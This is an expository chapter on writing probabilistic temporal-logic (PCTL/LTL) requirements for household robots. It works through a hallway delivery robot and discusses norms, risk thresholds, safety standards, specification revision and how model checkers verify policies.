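After modeling the people, doors and blocks, the designer must state the requirement exactly. In the hallway, the probability of contact over the whole trip must be at most 0.05. In PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), this is written P≤0.05 [F contact], where F means "at some point". Hansson and Jonsson published the logic in 1994 to state requirements such as "after a request, service follows within two seconds with probability at least 0.98". They adapted an older logic, CTL, whose formulas can require something of every possible run or of at least one. As *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) explains, PCTL replaces "every" and "at least one" with a probability. Robots need a requirement between these two. No policy in the hallway avoids contact on every run, and even the robot that always squeezes past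 avoids it on some.

### State formulas and path formulas

A state formula is true or false in a state of the model. A path formula is true or false of a path, which is one complete way the trip could go, written as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The sequence never ends, because a finished trip stays in its last state. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2011), in *Control of Markov Decision Processes from PCTL specifications*, give a typical grammar:

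state formulas: Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P⋈p [ψ]

path formulas: ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U≤k Φ | Φ U Φ

Here a is any label, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ⋈ stands for one of ≤, <, ≥ and >, p is a probability, and k is a number of steps. Designers also use ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", which they can define with ¬ and ∧. The operator P turns a path formula ψ into a state formula. For example, P≤p [ψ] holds in a state if the paths that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at most p. To judge a policy, the designer evaluates the formula in the Markov chain that the policy induces.

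The table lists the usual path operators, three of which are abbreviations. The last column gives an example for the hallway robot that always waits, starting in "occupied" and using state names as labels.

| Operator | Condition on the path | Plain reading | Example and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Φ (next) | s₁ satisfies Φ | Φ holds one step from now | X clear: 0.5 |
| Φ₁ U Φ₂ (until) | some sᵢ satisfies Φ₂, and every state before it satisfies Φ₁ | Φ₂ happens, and Φ₁ holds up to then | ¬contact U delivered: 0.99 |
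| Φ₁ U≤k Φ₂ (bounded until) | the same, with i at most k | as above, within k steps | ¬contact U≤3 delivered: 0.7425 |
| F Φ (eventually) | true U Φ | Φ happens at some point | F contact: 0.01 |
| G Φ (globally) | no state on the path violates Φ | Φ holds all the time | G ¬contact: 0.99 |
| Φ₁ W Φ₂ (weak until) | Φ₁ U Φ₂, or G Φ₁ | Φ₁ holds until Φ₂ happens, which may be never | ¬contact W delivered: 0.99 |

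Until and weak until have the same probability here only because every trip ends. If the person never leaves, the robot waits forever, so ¬contact U delivered has probability 0, since the drink never arrives, and ¬contact W delivered has probability 1. The two operators are easy to confuse, and even *Property Specification*, a section of the manual for the PRISM model checker, has U in the formula meant to illustrate W.

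### Requirements for a person, a dog, a cat and a cup

The thresholds in the following examples are only for illustration, since choosing them is a separate problem.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The robot touches the person on at most 5% of trips. | P≤0.05 [F contact] |
| On at least 90% of trips it delivers the drink without touching the person first. | P≥0.9 [¬contact U delivered] |
| On at least 90% of trips it delivers within three steps. | P≥0.9 [F≤3 delivered] |
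| If the dog comes near, the robot very probably stops within three steps. | P≥1 [G (dog_near → P≥0.95 [F≤3 stopped])] |
| If the robot has cornered the cat, the cat very probably has a way out one step later. | P≥1 [G (cat_cornered → P≥0.9 [X ¬cat_cornered])] |
| The robot almost never enters the doorway before the door is open. | P≥0.999 [¬in_doorway W door_open] |
| On at least 99% of trips the cup stays upright throughout. | P≥0.99 [G upright] |

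The first three formulas concern the original hallway, so the four policies from the first section can be tested against them.

| What the robot does in "occupied" | F contact (at most 0.05) | ¬contact U delivered (at least 0.9) | F≤3 delivered (at least 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| always PASS | 0.1, fails | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| always WAIT | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.7425, fails |
| PASS with probability 0.2, otherwise WAIT | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.835, fails |
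| WAIT up to twice, then PASS | 0.0325 | 0.9675 | 0.9675 |

Only the robot that counts its waits meets all three requirements. It is slower on average than the randomised robot (2.5 steps against 2.33), but it never takes more than three steps, while the randomised robot sometimes takes much longer. A low average doesn't guarantee that a robot meets a deadline, so a designer who cares about the deadline has to state it as a separate requirement.

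The dog formula needs its outer layer, P≥1 [G …], because PRISM checks a top-level bound only in the model's initial state. Without that layer, dog_near → P≥0.95 [F≤3 stopped] would be true whenever no dog was near at the start, whatever the robot did when one appeared later. The formula in the table still lets the robot stop for a single step and then drive at the dog, because F≤3 stopped requires only one moment of standing still. To make the robot stay stopped until the dog has gone, the designer can replace the inner part with P≥0.95 [F≤3 P≥1 [stopped W ¬dog_near]].

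### Rewriting "always" as "at most"

The grammar above has no G, and it doesn't need one. Every path either avoids contact for ever or contains a contact at some point, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Requiring the first to be at least 0.95 is the same as requiring the second to be at most 0.05:

P≥0.95 [G ¬contact] is equivalent to P≤0.05 [F contact].

P≥p [G Φ] is equivalent to P≤1−p [F ¬Φ]. Replacing G with F requires negating the condition, reversing the inequality, and changing p to 1 − p. A designer who converts P≥0.95 [G ¬contact] but forgets to change the number gets P≤0.95 [F contact], which allows contact on up to 19 trips out of 20.

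Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, give the corresponding rule for until. Applied to the hallway, it makes P≥0.9 [¬contact U delivered] equivalent to

P≤0.1 [(¬contact ∧ ¬delivered) W (contact ∧ ¬delivered)].

This is harder to read, but it shows the two ways a trip can fail. Either contact occurs before delivery, or the trip continues forever without contact or delivery. Together, these failures may make up at most 10% of trips.

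### Limiting the risk at every moment

P≤0.05 [F contact] limits the risk as it stands at the start of the trip. A stricter designer might ask that wherever the robot is before any contact, its future contact risk is at most 0.05. PCTL can express this because a formula that begins with P is itself a state formula, so it can go inside another one:

P≥1 [(P≤0.05 [F contact]) W contact].

The inner formula picks out the states where the remaining risk is at most 0.05. The outer formula requires the robot to stay in such states, with probability 1, until a contact happens, if one ever does.

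The robot that waits up to twice and then squeezes past satisfies the bound at the start, with a risk of 0.0325. If the person is still there after the first wait, there is a 0.5 chance that the hallway clears during the second, and GO then has a risk of 0.01. Otherwise the robot squeezes past, with a risk of 0.1. The remaining risk after the first wait is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.055, which is over the limit. If the person is still there after the second wait, the risk is 0.1. On half of all trips the person is still there after the first wait, so the robot violates the nested formula.

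The randomised robot keeps no count, so its risk is 0.04 whenever the hallway is occupied, and it satisfies the nested formula. The robot that always waits also satisfies it. However, both miss the three-step deadline, and no other policy can meet both requirements. A policy that keeps its risk within 0.05 at every moment can deliver within three steps on at most about 88% of trips.

Whether the nested version is better depends on what the designer owes to whom. The counting robot has a fine record over a year of deliveries, but it has a one-in-ten chance of bumping into anyone still there after two waits.

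Nested formulas can also reverse the ranking of policies. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) construct an MDP in which the best policy for avoiding a hazard altogether succeeds with probability 3/4. Their nested formula requires a policy to stay in states from which the chance of avoiding the hazard is at least 7/12. The first policy meets this requirement with probability 1/2, while another meets it with probability 2/3. They found the same pattern on a grid where a robot moves over a floor that becomes slippery towards one side. The best route for the nested requirement has a higher overall risk of an accident but is less likely to lead the robot into very risky places. They also prove that some nested formulas have no equivalent without nesting.

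Ohlmann and colleagues evaluate every P in a nested formula under a single policy, which is what a designer of one robot wants. For an MDP with its choices still open, the model checker PRISM instead requires each bound to hold under every policy. PASS then makes the inner formula false in "occupied", so the nested formula fails even though the robot that always waits satisfies it. To get the right answer, the designer has to check the chain induced by that robot's policy.

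Lahijanian and colleagues wrote nested formulas for a robot in a simulated building with 13 corridors and eight intersections, where some regions are unsafe and others only "relatively safe". In the simplest mission, the robot must reach the first destination without entering an unsafe region. This is written ¬U U D1, where the first U is the label "unsafe", the second is the operator "until", and D1 is the first destination. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.862. In another mission, the robot must also stay in regions from which the probability of "converging to" a relatively safe region is below 0.5, and the best probability of success falls to 0.152.

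The formula for that mission is (P<0.5 [X R] ∧ ¬U) U D1, where R labels the relatively safe regions. X covers only the next step, but "converging to" suggests eventually reaching such a region, which would need F. The robot follows the formula, so its behavior could reasonably surprise anyone who had read only the English version.

### Staying safe and getting there

A robot that never leaves the kitchen satisfies five of the seven listed formulas. It touches nobody, spills nothing, enters no doorway and is always stopped when the dog comes by. It also satisfies the cat formula, provided it hasn't parked across the cat's only way out. It fails the other two formulas because they require a delivery.

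A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Katoen and colleagues define this distinction precisely for probabilistic systems. They consider an observer who, after finitely many steps, knows every way the run could have gone so far and the probability of each. If a safety property is violated, this observer can prove it after some finite number of steps.

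Suppose a hallway robot takes PASS half the time and WAIT otherwise. Its total contact probability is 0.07, so it violates P≤0.05 [F contact]. It touches the person on the first step with probability 0.05, and on the second step, after one wait that changed nothing, with probability 0.0125. Together, these two paths have probability 0.0625, which already exceeds the limit, and later steps cannot lower it. A designer can examine these paths to see what went wrong.

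A liveness property like P≥0.9 [F delivered] has no such finite counterexample. However long the robot has delayed, it could still deliver the drink on the next step, so no finite record proves that it never will. With a deadline, as in P≥0.9 [F≤3 delivered], three steps are enough to show whether the robot delivered the drink in time, which is a good practical reason to prefer deadlines to open-ended requirements.

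The formula P≥0.9 [¬contact U delivered] is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Early contacts can violate it within a few steps. Endless waiting can also violate it, but no finite part of the robot's behaviour can show this. Katoen and colleagues prove that every property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part of this formula is P≥0.9 [¬contact W delivered], where W is the weak until operator, and a robot that waits forever satisfies it.

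Writing "less than" instead of "at most" can also stop a formula from being a safety property. The robot that always waits has a contact probability of exactly 0.01, so it violates P<0.01 [F contact]. But its probability of contact within k steps is 0.01 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ⁻¹), which stays below 0.01 for every k. No finite number of steps is enough to show the violation, so this formula isn't a safety property, although P≤0.01 [F contact] is. Katoen and colleagues leave strict bounds out of the part of PCTL that they use to describe safety, because the safety part of a formula such as P>0.5 [a U b] cannot be written in PCTL.

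The designer can rule out the robot in the kitchen by combining a safety requirement with one for progress, as in P≤0.05 [F contact] ∧ P≥0.9 [F≤3 delivered]. In the hallway, the counting robot satisfies both.

### One probability for the whole run

In PCTL, every temporal operator needs its own P. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the same operators but lets them nest freely, and the designer puts one probability bound around the whole formula. Suppose the robot has to deliver the drink and then return to its charger. In LTL, with a bound of 0.9, this is

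P≥0.9 [F (delivered ∧ F charging)].

The closest PCTL formula is P≥0.9 [F (delivered ∧ P≥0.9 [F charging])]. A robot that delivers on 90% of its trips and returns to its charger after 90% of its deliveries satisfies this formula, but it fails the LTL one because it completes both parts on only 81% of trips.

This gap appears in the third mission of Lahijanian and colleagues. The robot must reach the first destination and then have at least a 0.5 chance of reaching the second by an acceptable route. The highest probability of satisfying this nested formula is 0.456, but the robot completes the journey with probability only 0.259. It also has to change policy at the first destination, because the first policy is designed only to get it there. In 500 simulated runs, the robot reached the first destination in 43.5% and both in 24.4%.

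The difference can be larger when events repeat. The PCTL formula for the dog requires at least a 0.95 chance of stopping each time the dog comes near. The LTL formula P≥0.95 [G (dog_near → F≤3 stopped)] requires the robot to stop in time at every approach on at least 95% of trips. If the dog comes near ten times on a trip, and the outcomes are independent, a robot that stops in time with probability 0.95 at each approach will do so at all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. To satisfy the LTL formula, it would need a probability of about 0.995 at each approach. Both formulas are reasonable readings of "very probably stops".

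LTL cannot express the nested risk limit because an LTL formula describes a single run, which either contains a contact or doesn't. The risk remaining halfway through a run depends on all the ways the run could continue, and only an inner P can express that. PCTL* contains both PCTL and LTL with a probability bound. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* credits PCTL* to Aziz, Singhal and Balarin, and PRISM supports it.

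Kwiatkowska and colleagues list several kinds of requirement that LTL expresses compactly. G F charging means that the robot returns to its charger again and again for ever, and F G parked that it eventually parks and stays parked. Many robot tasks have an end, however, and for these a smaller part of LTL is enough. A co-safe formula is one whose satisfaction always shows in finite time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give two examples with a pair of goals: (F a₁) ∧ (F a₂) if the robot may reach them in any order, and F (a₁ ∧ F a₂) if it must reach a₂ at or after a₁. In practice, PRISM accepts as co-safe any formula that uses only the temporal operators X, U and F. (Negation has to stay on the labels, since otherwise G could return in disguise as ¬F¬.)

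Co-safe formulas suit robots because a finite log is enough to prove that the robot has completed the task. They are also easier to check than full LTL, which requires an analysis of where the robot could remain forever. Success happens at a definite moment, so a designer can also ask for the expected time or energy used to reach it.

PRISM defines the expected number of steps to a goal as infinite if the probability of reaching the goal is less than 1. In the hallway, every policy carries some risk of contact, so the expected number of steps to "delivered" is infinite for all of them. The designer has to ask instead for the expected number of steps to "delivered or contact", which is three for the robot that always waits, as calculated earlier.

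G ¬contact isn't co-safe, because no finite log is enough to prove that a robot will never touch anyone. Designers who want to stay within the co-safe part therefore use the until operator to require avoidance only up to some event, as in ¬contact U delivered. Once the robot has delivered without contact, this formula stays satisfied even if the robot knocks someone over on its way back.

One remedy is to move the end of the task to the charger by writing ¬contact U (delivered ∧ (¬contact U charging)). Another is to use a formula outside the co-safe fragment, P≥0.9 [(F delivered) ∧ (G ¬contact)]. Two separate PCTL bounds, P≥0.9 [F delivered] and P≤0.05 [F contact], are weaker, since together they guarantee only that at least 85% of trips include a delivery and no contact. If the model stops at delivery, as the hallway model does, none of these formulas helps until the designer adds states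 for the way back.

### From instructions to formulas

Few people who will own a robot can write such formulas, and language models now do some of the translation from ordinary language. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, built a translator small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. It chooses each symbol of an LTL formula from a list of permitted ones, so the formula is always grammatical. They point out that a grammatical formula can still mean something the user didn't intend, and they count a translation as correct only if it is true of exactly the same runs as the intended formula.

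The intended formula can itself be debatable. In one of their examples, a robot that is at street 5 must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. Their formula is

G (street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)).

With the strong until, the robot must go to house 4 at some point after every visit to street 5. An ordinary speaker might have meant only that the robot must stay out of the parking lot until it goes to house 4, even if it never does, which requires the weak until, W.

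Ready-made templates offer another way to avoid mistakes. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, drew up 22 of them from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. Their templates are in LTL and CTL, so a designer who needs a probability has to add it. An older general collection, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, has a template for "P is false before R". For "no contact before delivery" it gives

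F delivered → (¬contact U delivered).

This formula applies only to runs in which the robot eventually delivers. In the hallway model, a contact ends the trip, so no run contains both a contact and a delivery, and the formula is true of every run under every policy. A robot that always squeezes past satisfies it with probability 1, even though it touches the person on one trip in ten. A designer can catch this kind of mistake by first testing a new formula on a policy that should fail it.

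## Can appropriate behaviour be specified, and who sets the thresholds?

Safety means that the robot does no harm. Appropriateness, which Pathak and colleagues also counted as part of smooth interaction, means that it doesn't intrude, offend or give people unpleasant surprises. A safe robot can still behave inappropriately, for example by rolling into a bedroom, talking over a phone call, or standing behind somebody for so long that they feel watched.

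The logic handles both in the same way, provided that the model has a label for the offence. Suppose people in the hallway mind a robot that is still standing behind them after three steps. No trip returns to "occupied" once it has left, so the designer can limit this with an LTL formula inside a probability bound:

P≤0.1 [X X X occupied].

| What the robot does in "occupied" | Contact (at most 0.05) | Still behind the person after three steps (at most 0.1) |
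|---|---|---|
| always PASS | 0.1, fails | 0 |
| always WAIT | 0.01 | 0.125, fails |
| PASS with probability 0.2, otherwise WAIT | 0.04 | 0.064 |
| WAIT up to twice, then PASS | 0.0325 | 0 |

The robot that always waits is the safest of the four and the only one that hovers too often.

### Norms written as formulas

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, gave a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot four norms in LTL. It should keep the rooms clean, avoid damage to itself, keep humans from being injured, and not talk to people while they are speaking. They class the last as a social norm, and write it for every human h as

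G (human(h) → (¬talk U ¬talking(h))).

At every moment, the robot must stay silent until person h is no longer speaking. The weak until, W, would suit this norm better than U, because under U the robot would violate the norm if h never stopped talking, even if it stayed silent throughout.

The four norms have weights of 1, 200, 40,000 and 5, in the order above. When the robot cannot obey them all, it may suspend a norm for a step at a cost equal to the norm's weight, and each step of delay reduces the cost by 1%. In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor and a person in the next room is on the phone. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, at a cost of 200. The robot could instead warn the person and leave the glass where it is. The person is still on the phone with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives, and the room then stays dirty for ever, so the expected cost is

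5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96.

The robot therefore interrupts the call. The rudeness accounts for only 3.96 of the total penalty, and the dirty floor for the other 100. If penalties shrank by 0.1% per step instead of 1%, the penalty for the dirty floor would be 1,000 and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Its behaviour thus depends on the discount rate, which looks like a technical setting. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves say it is debatable whether future violations should count as less wrong.

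Another approach is to write the exceptions into the rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It calls these SLEEC rules, after the five adjectives in the title. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding the person on the floor. If the person doesn't assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

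Automatic checks found two faults in this rule. First, if a smoke alarm sounds soon after the fall, a second rule requires a call within two minutes, and the robot cannot obey both. Second, an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot is not allowed to call for help when it is needed most. In the revised rule, the ban on calling without assent applies only if the person is responsive, and it lasts one minute. The robot therefore needs a way to tell whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

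SLEEC rules contain no probabilities. With one-minute steps, the revised duty to call could be written in PCTL as

P≥1 [G ((fall_detected ∧ (assents ∨ ¬responsive)) → P≥0.99 [F≤4 call])],

where the added 0.99 allows for a failed connection. The shorter ban has a drawback, because after one minute the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against the wishes of somebody who has clearly refused. An exception for smoke would have resolved the conflict without weakening the refusal. Calinescu and colleagues do in fact give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how the robot runs.

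Recent work on home robots covers both kinds of rule. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, write household safety rules in LTL and CTL. One forbids running a microwave with metal inside:

G ¬(microwave_on ∧ metal_inside).

They also asked language models to translate such rules from English. The most accurate model they report, DeepSeek-V3.1, produced a formula equivalent to the intended one 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Zhan and colleagues chose not to use probabilistic model checkers, partly because there is no tractable probabilistic model of a language model's output. A robot controlled directly by a language model has no table of action probabilities from which to build a Markov chain.

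Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, test AI models that control a simulated household robot. One set of episodes follows a Korean family at Lunar New Year, with stated customs such as serving elders before children. As a formula, this custom would be

¬child_served W elders_served.

Kim and colleagues reversed the customs in 11 episodes to test whether the models were following the stated rule or their own prior knowledge. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed the original version, it also passed the reversed one. A designer using formulas can make the same change by rewriting one line. Even with the customs spelled out, the best models failed about one in eight of the New Year episodes.

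People leave many norms unstated, and *NormAct* (2026) tests whether robots comply with them, including one about keeping out of private rooms. The formula G ¬in_private_room expresses that norm, but somebody has to decide which rooms are private, and for whom. Broader values are even harder to express as formulas. The list of household norms in *RobotValues* (2026) includes "Protect human privacy", which no sensor reading can establish as true or false. For such values, Calinescu and colleagues look for a proxy that the robot can detect, and their rules use assent as a proxy for autonomy.

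### Can the list ever be complete?

Critics of such lists object that appropriate behaviour depends on context, and that nobody can list every context in advance. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) discusses a care robot that should open the curtains when its user asks, unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, the robot should open them anyway. A sleeping visitor or a window cleaner outside could call for further exceptions. Ten such yes-or-no facts give 1,024 situations, and the designer may have missed other relevant facts. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing, who argued in 1950 that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every conceivable circumstance.

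Many of these facts are also matters of degree. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the user is distressed" can be partly true. In PCTL, a label is either true or false in each state, so the designer has to decide how distressed the user must be for the label to apply.

*Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes mistakes made by robots that gave reminders in family homes. One robot mistook a daughter for her mother and gave her the mother's reminder. Another reminded a boy about screen-time limits while he was reading a book with a friend. A third misjudged how messy a floor was because a door was closed. Even a perfect list of rules would not have prevented the first and third mistakes, because the robots were wrong about the facts. A formula that refers to the mother offers little protection if the robot labels the daughter as the mother.

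Designers can reply that an incomplete list still rules out known offences. A policy proven to stay out of the bedroom will do so even if nobody has written a rule about curtains. Adding a formula to the list can rule out more policies, but it never allows one that was already ruled out.

This is a good reply, but an added rule can still make the robot behave worse. It may exclude something valuable, as the rule about assent excluded help for an unconscious person. Calinescu and colleagues describe a tool that checks for this by testing whether the robot can still serve its purpose. The robot may also avoid one offence by committing another that the rules don't cover. If the hallway robot had to avoid hovering but had no limit on contact, the fastest compliant policy would be to squeeze past everybody. After adding a rule, a designer should therefore recompute the best policy and check what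 the robot now does instead.

### What a small risk adds up to

A bound of 0.001 on the probability of contact per trip sounds strict. But a robot that makes ten trips a day makes 3,650 a year, and if the trips are independent, the probability of at least one contact in that year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.974.

The household should expect three or four contacts. The hallway bound of 0.05 is far looser and allows an average of one contact every two days if the robot meets somebody on every trip. To keep the risk of any contact over a whole year at 5%, the designer would need a bound of about 0.000014 per trip, or one contact in 71,000 trips. A manufacturer with 1,000 such robots in use would still expect contacts in about 50 homes a year, so a risk that a household accepts may look too high to the manufacturer or a regulator.

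The unit of exposure therefore matters as much as the number. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* gives the probability of human injury per row transition (each move from one row of plants to the next), so a robot that changes rows 100 times a night exposes people to that risk 100 times.

The multiplication above assumes that trips are independent, which they may not be. Suppose 1% of robots leave the factory with a faulty sensor and touch somebody on one trip in ten, while the rest never touch anybody. The average risk is still 0.001 per trip, but 99% of homes have no contacts and the others have about one a day. A bound on the average risk per trip would hold equally for this fleet and for one in which every home has a few contacts a year.

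To cover such cases, the designer can model the robot's whole working life, with one trip following another and faults persisting between them, and impose

P≤0.05 [F≤k contact],

where k is the number of steps in that life. The limit k is necessary. If every trip carries at least some fixed risk, however small, a robot that runs for ever will touch somebody with probability 1, and no policy could satisfy the formula without the limit. The formula also ignores everything after the first contact, since F contact is already true by then. A robot that has bumped into one person loses nothing under this formula by bumping into ten more. The designer can prevent this by also bounding the expected number of contacts.

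### How bad is a contact?

The label "contact" covers both a brushed sleeve and a scald. Suppose one contact in 100 spills the hot drink on somebody and scalds them. The bound of 0.05 then allows a 0.0005 probability of a scald per trip, which gives an 84% chance of at least one scald in a year. Few households would accept that risk, although they might tolerate the brushed sleeves.

The designer can split the label and give each part its own limit, for example P≤0.05 [F brush] and P≤0.000001 [F scald]. A weighted sum of the harms would need only one limit, but it would let the robot offset a higher risk of scalds by avoiding enough brushes. Separate limits also show where changing the equipment would help, such as adding a lid to the cup to make scalds rarer without changing the policy.

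*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) derives its requirements from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong. One requirement is that a robot helping somebody to dress has at most a 10% probability of having to abort the task. With one attempt each morning, a robot at that limit would abort at least once in 52% of weeks. That rate may be tolerable if the only result is an unfinished sleeve, but it would be unacceptable if the person were bruised each time.

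A hazard analysis can identify the events worth limiting, but somebody has to decide how often each may happen. The rule language in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) works from ethical priorities that somebody has already settled. Calinescu and colleagues would involve ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users in these decisions. They expect these groups to disagree, and call for agreed ways to negotiate and to decide when a set of rules is good enough.

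### Do safety standards supply the numbers?

Thresholds might come from standards published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its current edition dates from 2025 and became a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive in September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm. The scope of its first part, set out in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots, healthcare robots and household products, so that part doesn't apply to a robot that carries drinks around a home.

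ISO 13482 covers service robots. The final draft of its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in the approval phase in 2026 and takes account of physical contact between robots and people. ISO/TS 15066 covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people, and limits the force and pressure of contact according to the part of the body touched. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates ISO/TS 15066, which will later become a separate standard.

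These standards do contain failure rates, but for the safety equipment. The old ISO 10218 demanded the same reliability of all safety-related control functions, whereas the new one, as IBF Solutions explains, lists the functions and assigns a level to each. One of the permitted options given in KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by a maker of automation equipment, is a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Over ten years at eight hours a day, or 29,200 hours, this adds up to about 0.013. With one-hour steps, the PCTL bound is

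P≤0.013 [F≤29200 stop_failed],

where "stop_failed" means that the function that should stop the robot near a person has failed.

This bound does not limit how often the robot touches people while all its equipment is working. On a six-minute trip, the probability that such a failure begins is at most 4.43 × 10⁻⁸, about 300 times smaller than the contact risk of 0.000014 calculated above. A robot could comfortably meet the standard's failure rate and still touch someone every week, because people step into its path. To bound the probability of contact, the designer must add the probability of contact while the equipment is working, which has to come from a model of the people.

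Force limits are easier to use, because they define a label. If "over_limit" marks every state in which a contact exceeds the permitted force, the requirement is P≥1 [G ¬over_limit], or a slightly lower probability if certainty is out of reach. A model made of cells and steps doesn't include forces, but an engineer can calculate the speed below which a collision stays within the limit. The designer can then prove

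P≥1 [G (near_person → slow)].

Such a limit permits gentle contact, whereas the hallway's side condition counts every touch. The limit also leaves the designer to choose how often gentle contact may happen. Since these are safety standards, a designer cannot expect them to specify how many phone calls a robot may interrupt.

### When no policy complies

Two requirements can each be reasonable but impossible to meet together. Suppose the hallway robot may touch somebody on at most 1.2% of trips, and may still be stuck behind the person after three steps on at most 10% of trips. The robot can meet the first requirement by always waiting, or the second by always passing. But to meet the second with as little contact as possible, it has to wait for two steps and then, if the person is still in the way, squeeze past one time in five, which brings the contact risk to 1.45%. The designer can raise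 the first limit to 1.45%, or keep it and raise the second to about 11.4%.

Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, automate this kind of choice. In their example, a home robot must take a tray of dishes from the common room to the kitchen without breaking them and without passing through the bedroom:

(¬break ∧ ¬bedroom) U (¬break ∧ kitchen).

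An object partly blocks the direct route, so the robot succeeds there with probability only 0.6 and otherwise breaks the dishes. The route through the bedroom always succeeds. The user assigns a penalty to each departure from the formula: 1 for treating the bedroom as if it were the common room, 10 for stopping somewhere other than the kitchen, and a prohibitive amount for anything else, including broken dishes. The program computes the best combinations of success probability and expected penalty. The success probability is 0.6 with no violation and rises to 1 with a penalty of 1, when the robot always goes through the bedroom. The robot can achieve any probability in between by choosing its route at random. To succeed with probability 0.9, it would go through the bedroom on three trips out of four.

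The results depend heavily on what the user allows. In a larger simulation, a robot had to visit three regions in order while avoiding obstacles, and succeeded with probability 0.36. When it could skip the hardest region, this rose to 0.88. At the highest permitted cost the probability reached 1, because the robot stayed where it was and the revised task counted its starting point as all three regions. Nothing of the original task remained, yet the revision was within the limit the user had set. A probability of success after revision therefore means little unless the revised requirement is stated with it. The person who sets the costs may also not be the person affected by the revision, who in the dishes example is whoever sleeps in the bedroom.

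In *Negotiating the Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Motion Specifications*, Cizelj and Belta have a human supervisor approve each change to the specification. Their simulated vehicle must collect a load, pass through a test region and deliver the load, while avoiding unsafe regions. If the supervisor finds the probability of success too low, the program proposes relaxing the PCTL formula by accepting another destination, dropping something the vehicle had to avoid, or lowering one of the inner probability thresholds. None of these changes can reduce the probability of success, and the opposite changes cannot increase it.

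The original mission was guaranteed to succeed with a probability of at least 0.68. The supervisor raised this to 0.85 by allowing the vehicle to cross one type of test region before collecting the load. In another run, some of the delivery points became unavailable while the vehicle was moving, and the guaranteed probability for the updated mission was 0.63. The program took 23 seconds to compute the first policy and 6 seconds to update it during the run. The update was faster partly because it reused earlier results. At these speeds, a supervisor could consider a few alternatives before a trip, but a person standing in a hallway would notice the delay.

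The supervisor may also reject every proposed relaxation. Calinescu and colleagues treat cancelling the robot as a valid result of their process, whether the cause is disagreement about the rules, a capability that costs too much, or a robot that is no longer useful once it obeys the rules.

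## How is a policy proved to satisfy a side condition?

To check a policy, a model checker builds the Markov chain that the policy induces, calculates the probability of the behavior the formula describes, and compares that probability with the formula's bound. The hallway example is small enough to do this by hand.

### From a formula to equations

Suppose the robot passes with probability q each time it finds the hallway occupied, and otherwise waits. To build the chain, the checker multiplies each row of the MDP's table by the probability that the robot chooses that action, then adds the results for each state. From "occupied", the robot delivers with probability 0.9q and makes contact with probability 0.1q. The hallway clears with probability 0.5(1 − q), and stays occupied with the same probability. The row for "clear" doesn't change.

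The checker evaluates the formula from the innermost part outwards. For P≤0.05 [F contact], it marks the states labelled "contact", calculates each state's probability of ever reaching a marked state, and then finds the states where this probability is at most 0.05. The policy complies if the initial state is one of them.

The result is again a set of marked states, so the checker can use it as a label inside a larger formula. In P≥1 [(P≤0.05 [F contact]) W contact], for example, the inner formula becomes a label. For the robot that waits up to twice and then passes, the checker gives this label to the first look but not the second. The robot reaches the second look with probability 0.5, so the outer formula fails.

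Before calculating any probabilities, the checker searches the chain as a graph, looking only at which steps are possible. It works backwards from "contact" to find every state from which contact can happen. All other states, here only "delivered", have probability 0. A second search finds the states from which contact is certain, here only "contact" itself.

Each remaining state has one linear equation, because its probability is the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by how likely each successor is. For "clear", this gives 0.01. For "occupied", write c for the contact risk:

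c = 0.1q × 1 + 0.9q × 0 + 0.5(1 − q) × 0.01 + 0.5(1 − q) × c.

Moving the last term to the left gives 0.5(1 + q)c = 0.005 + 0.095q, and therefore

c = (0.01 + 0.19q)/(1 + q).

This matches the earlier risks of 0.01 for always waiting (q = 0), 0.04 for q = 0.2 and 0.1 for always passing (q = 1).

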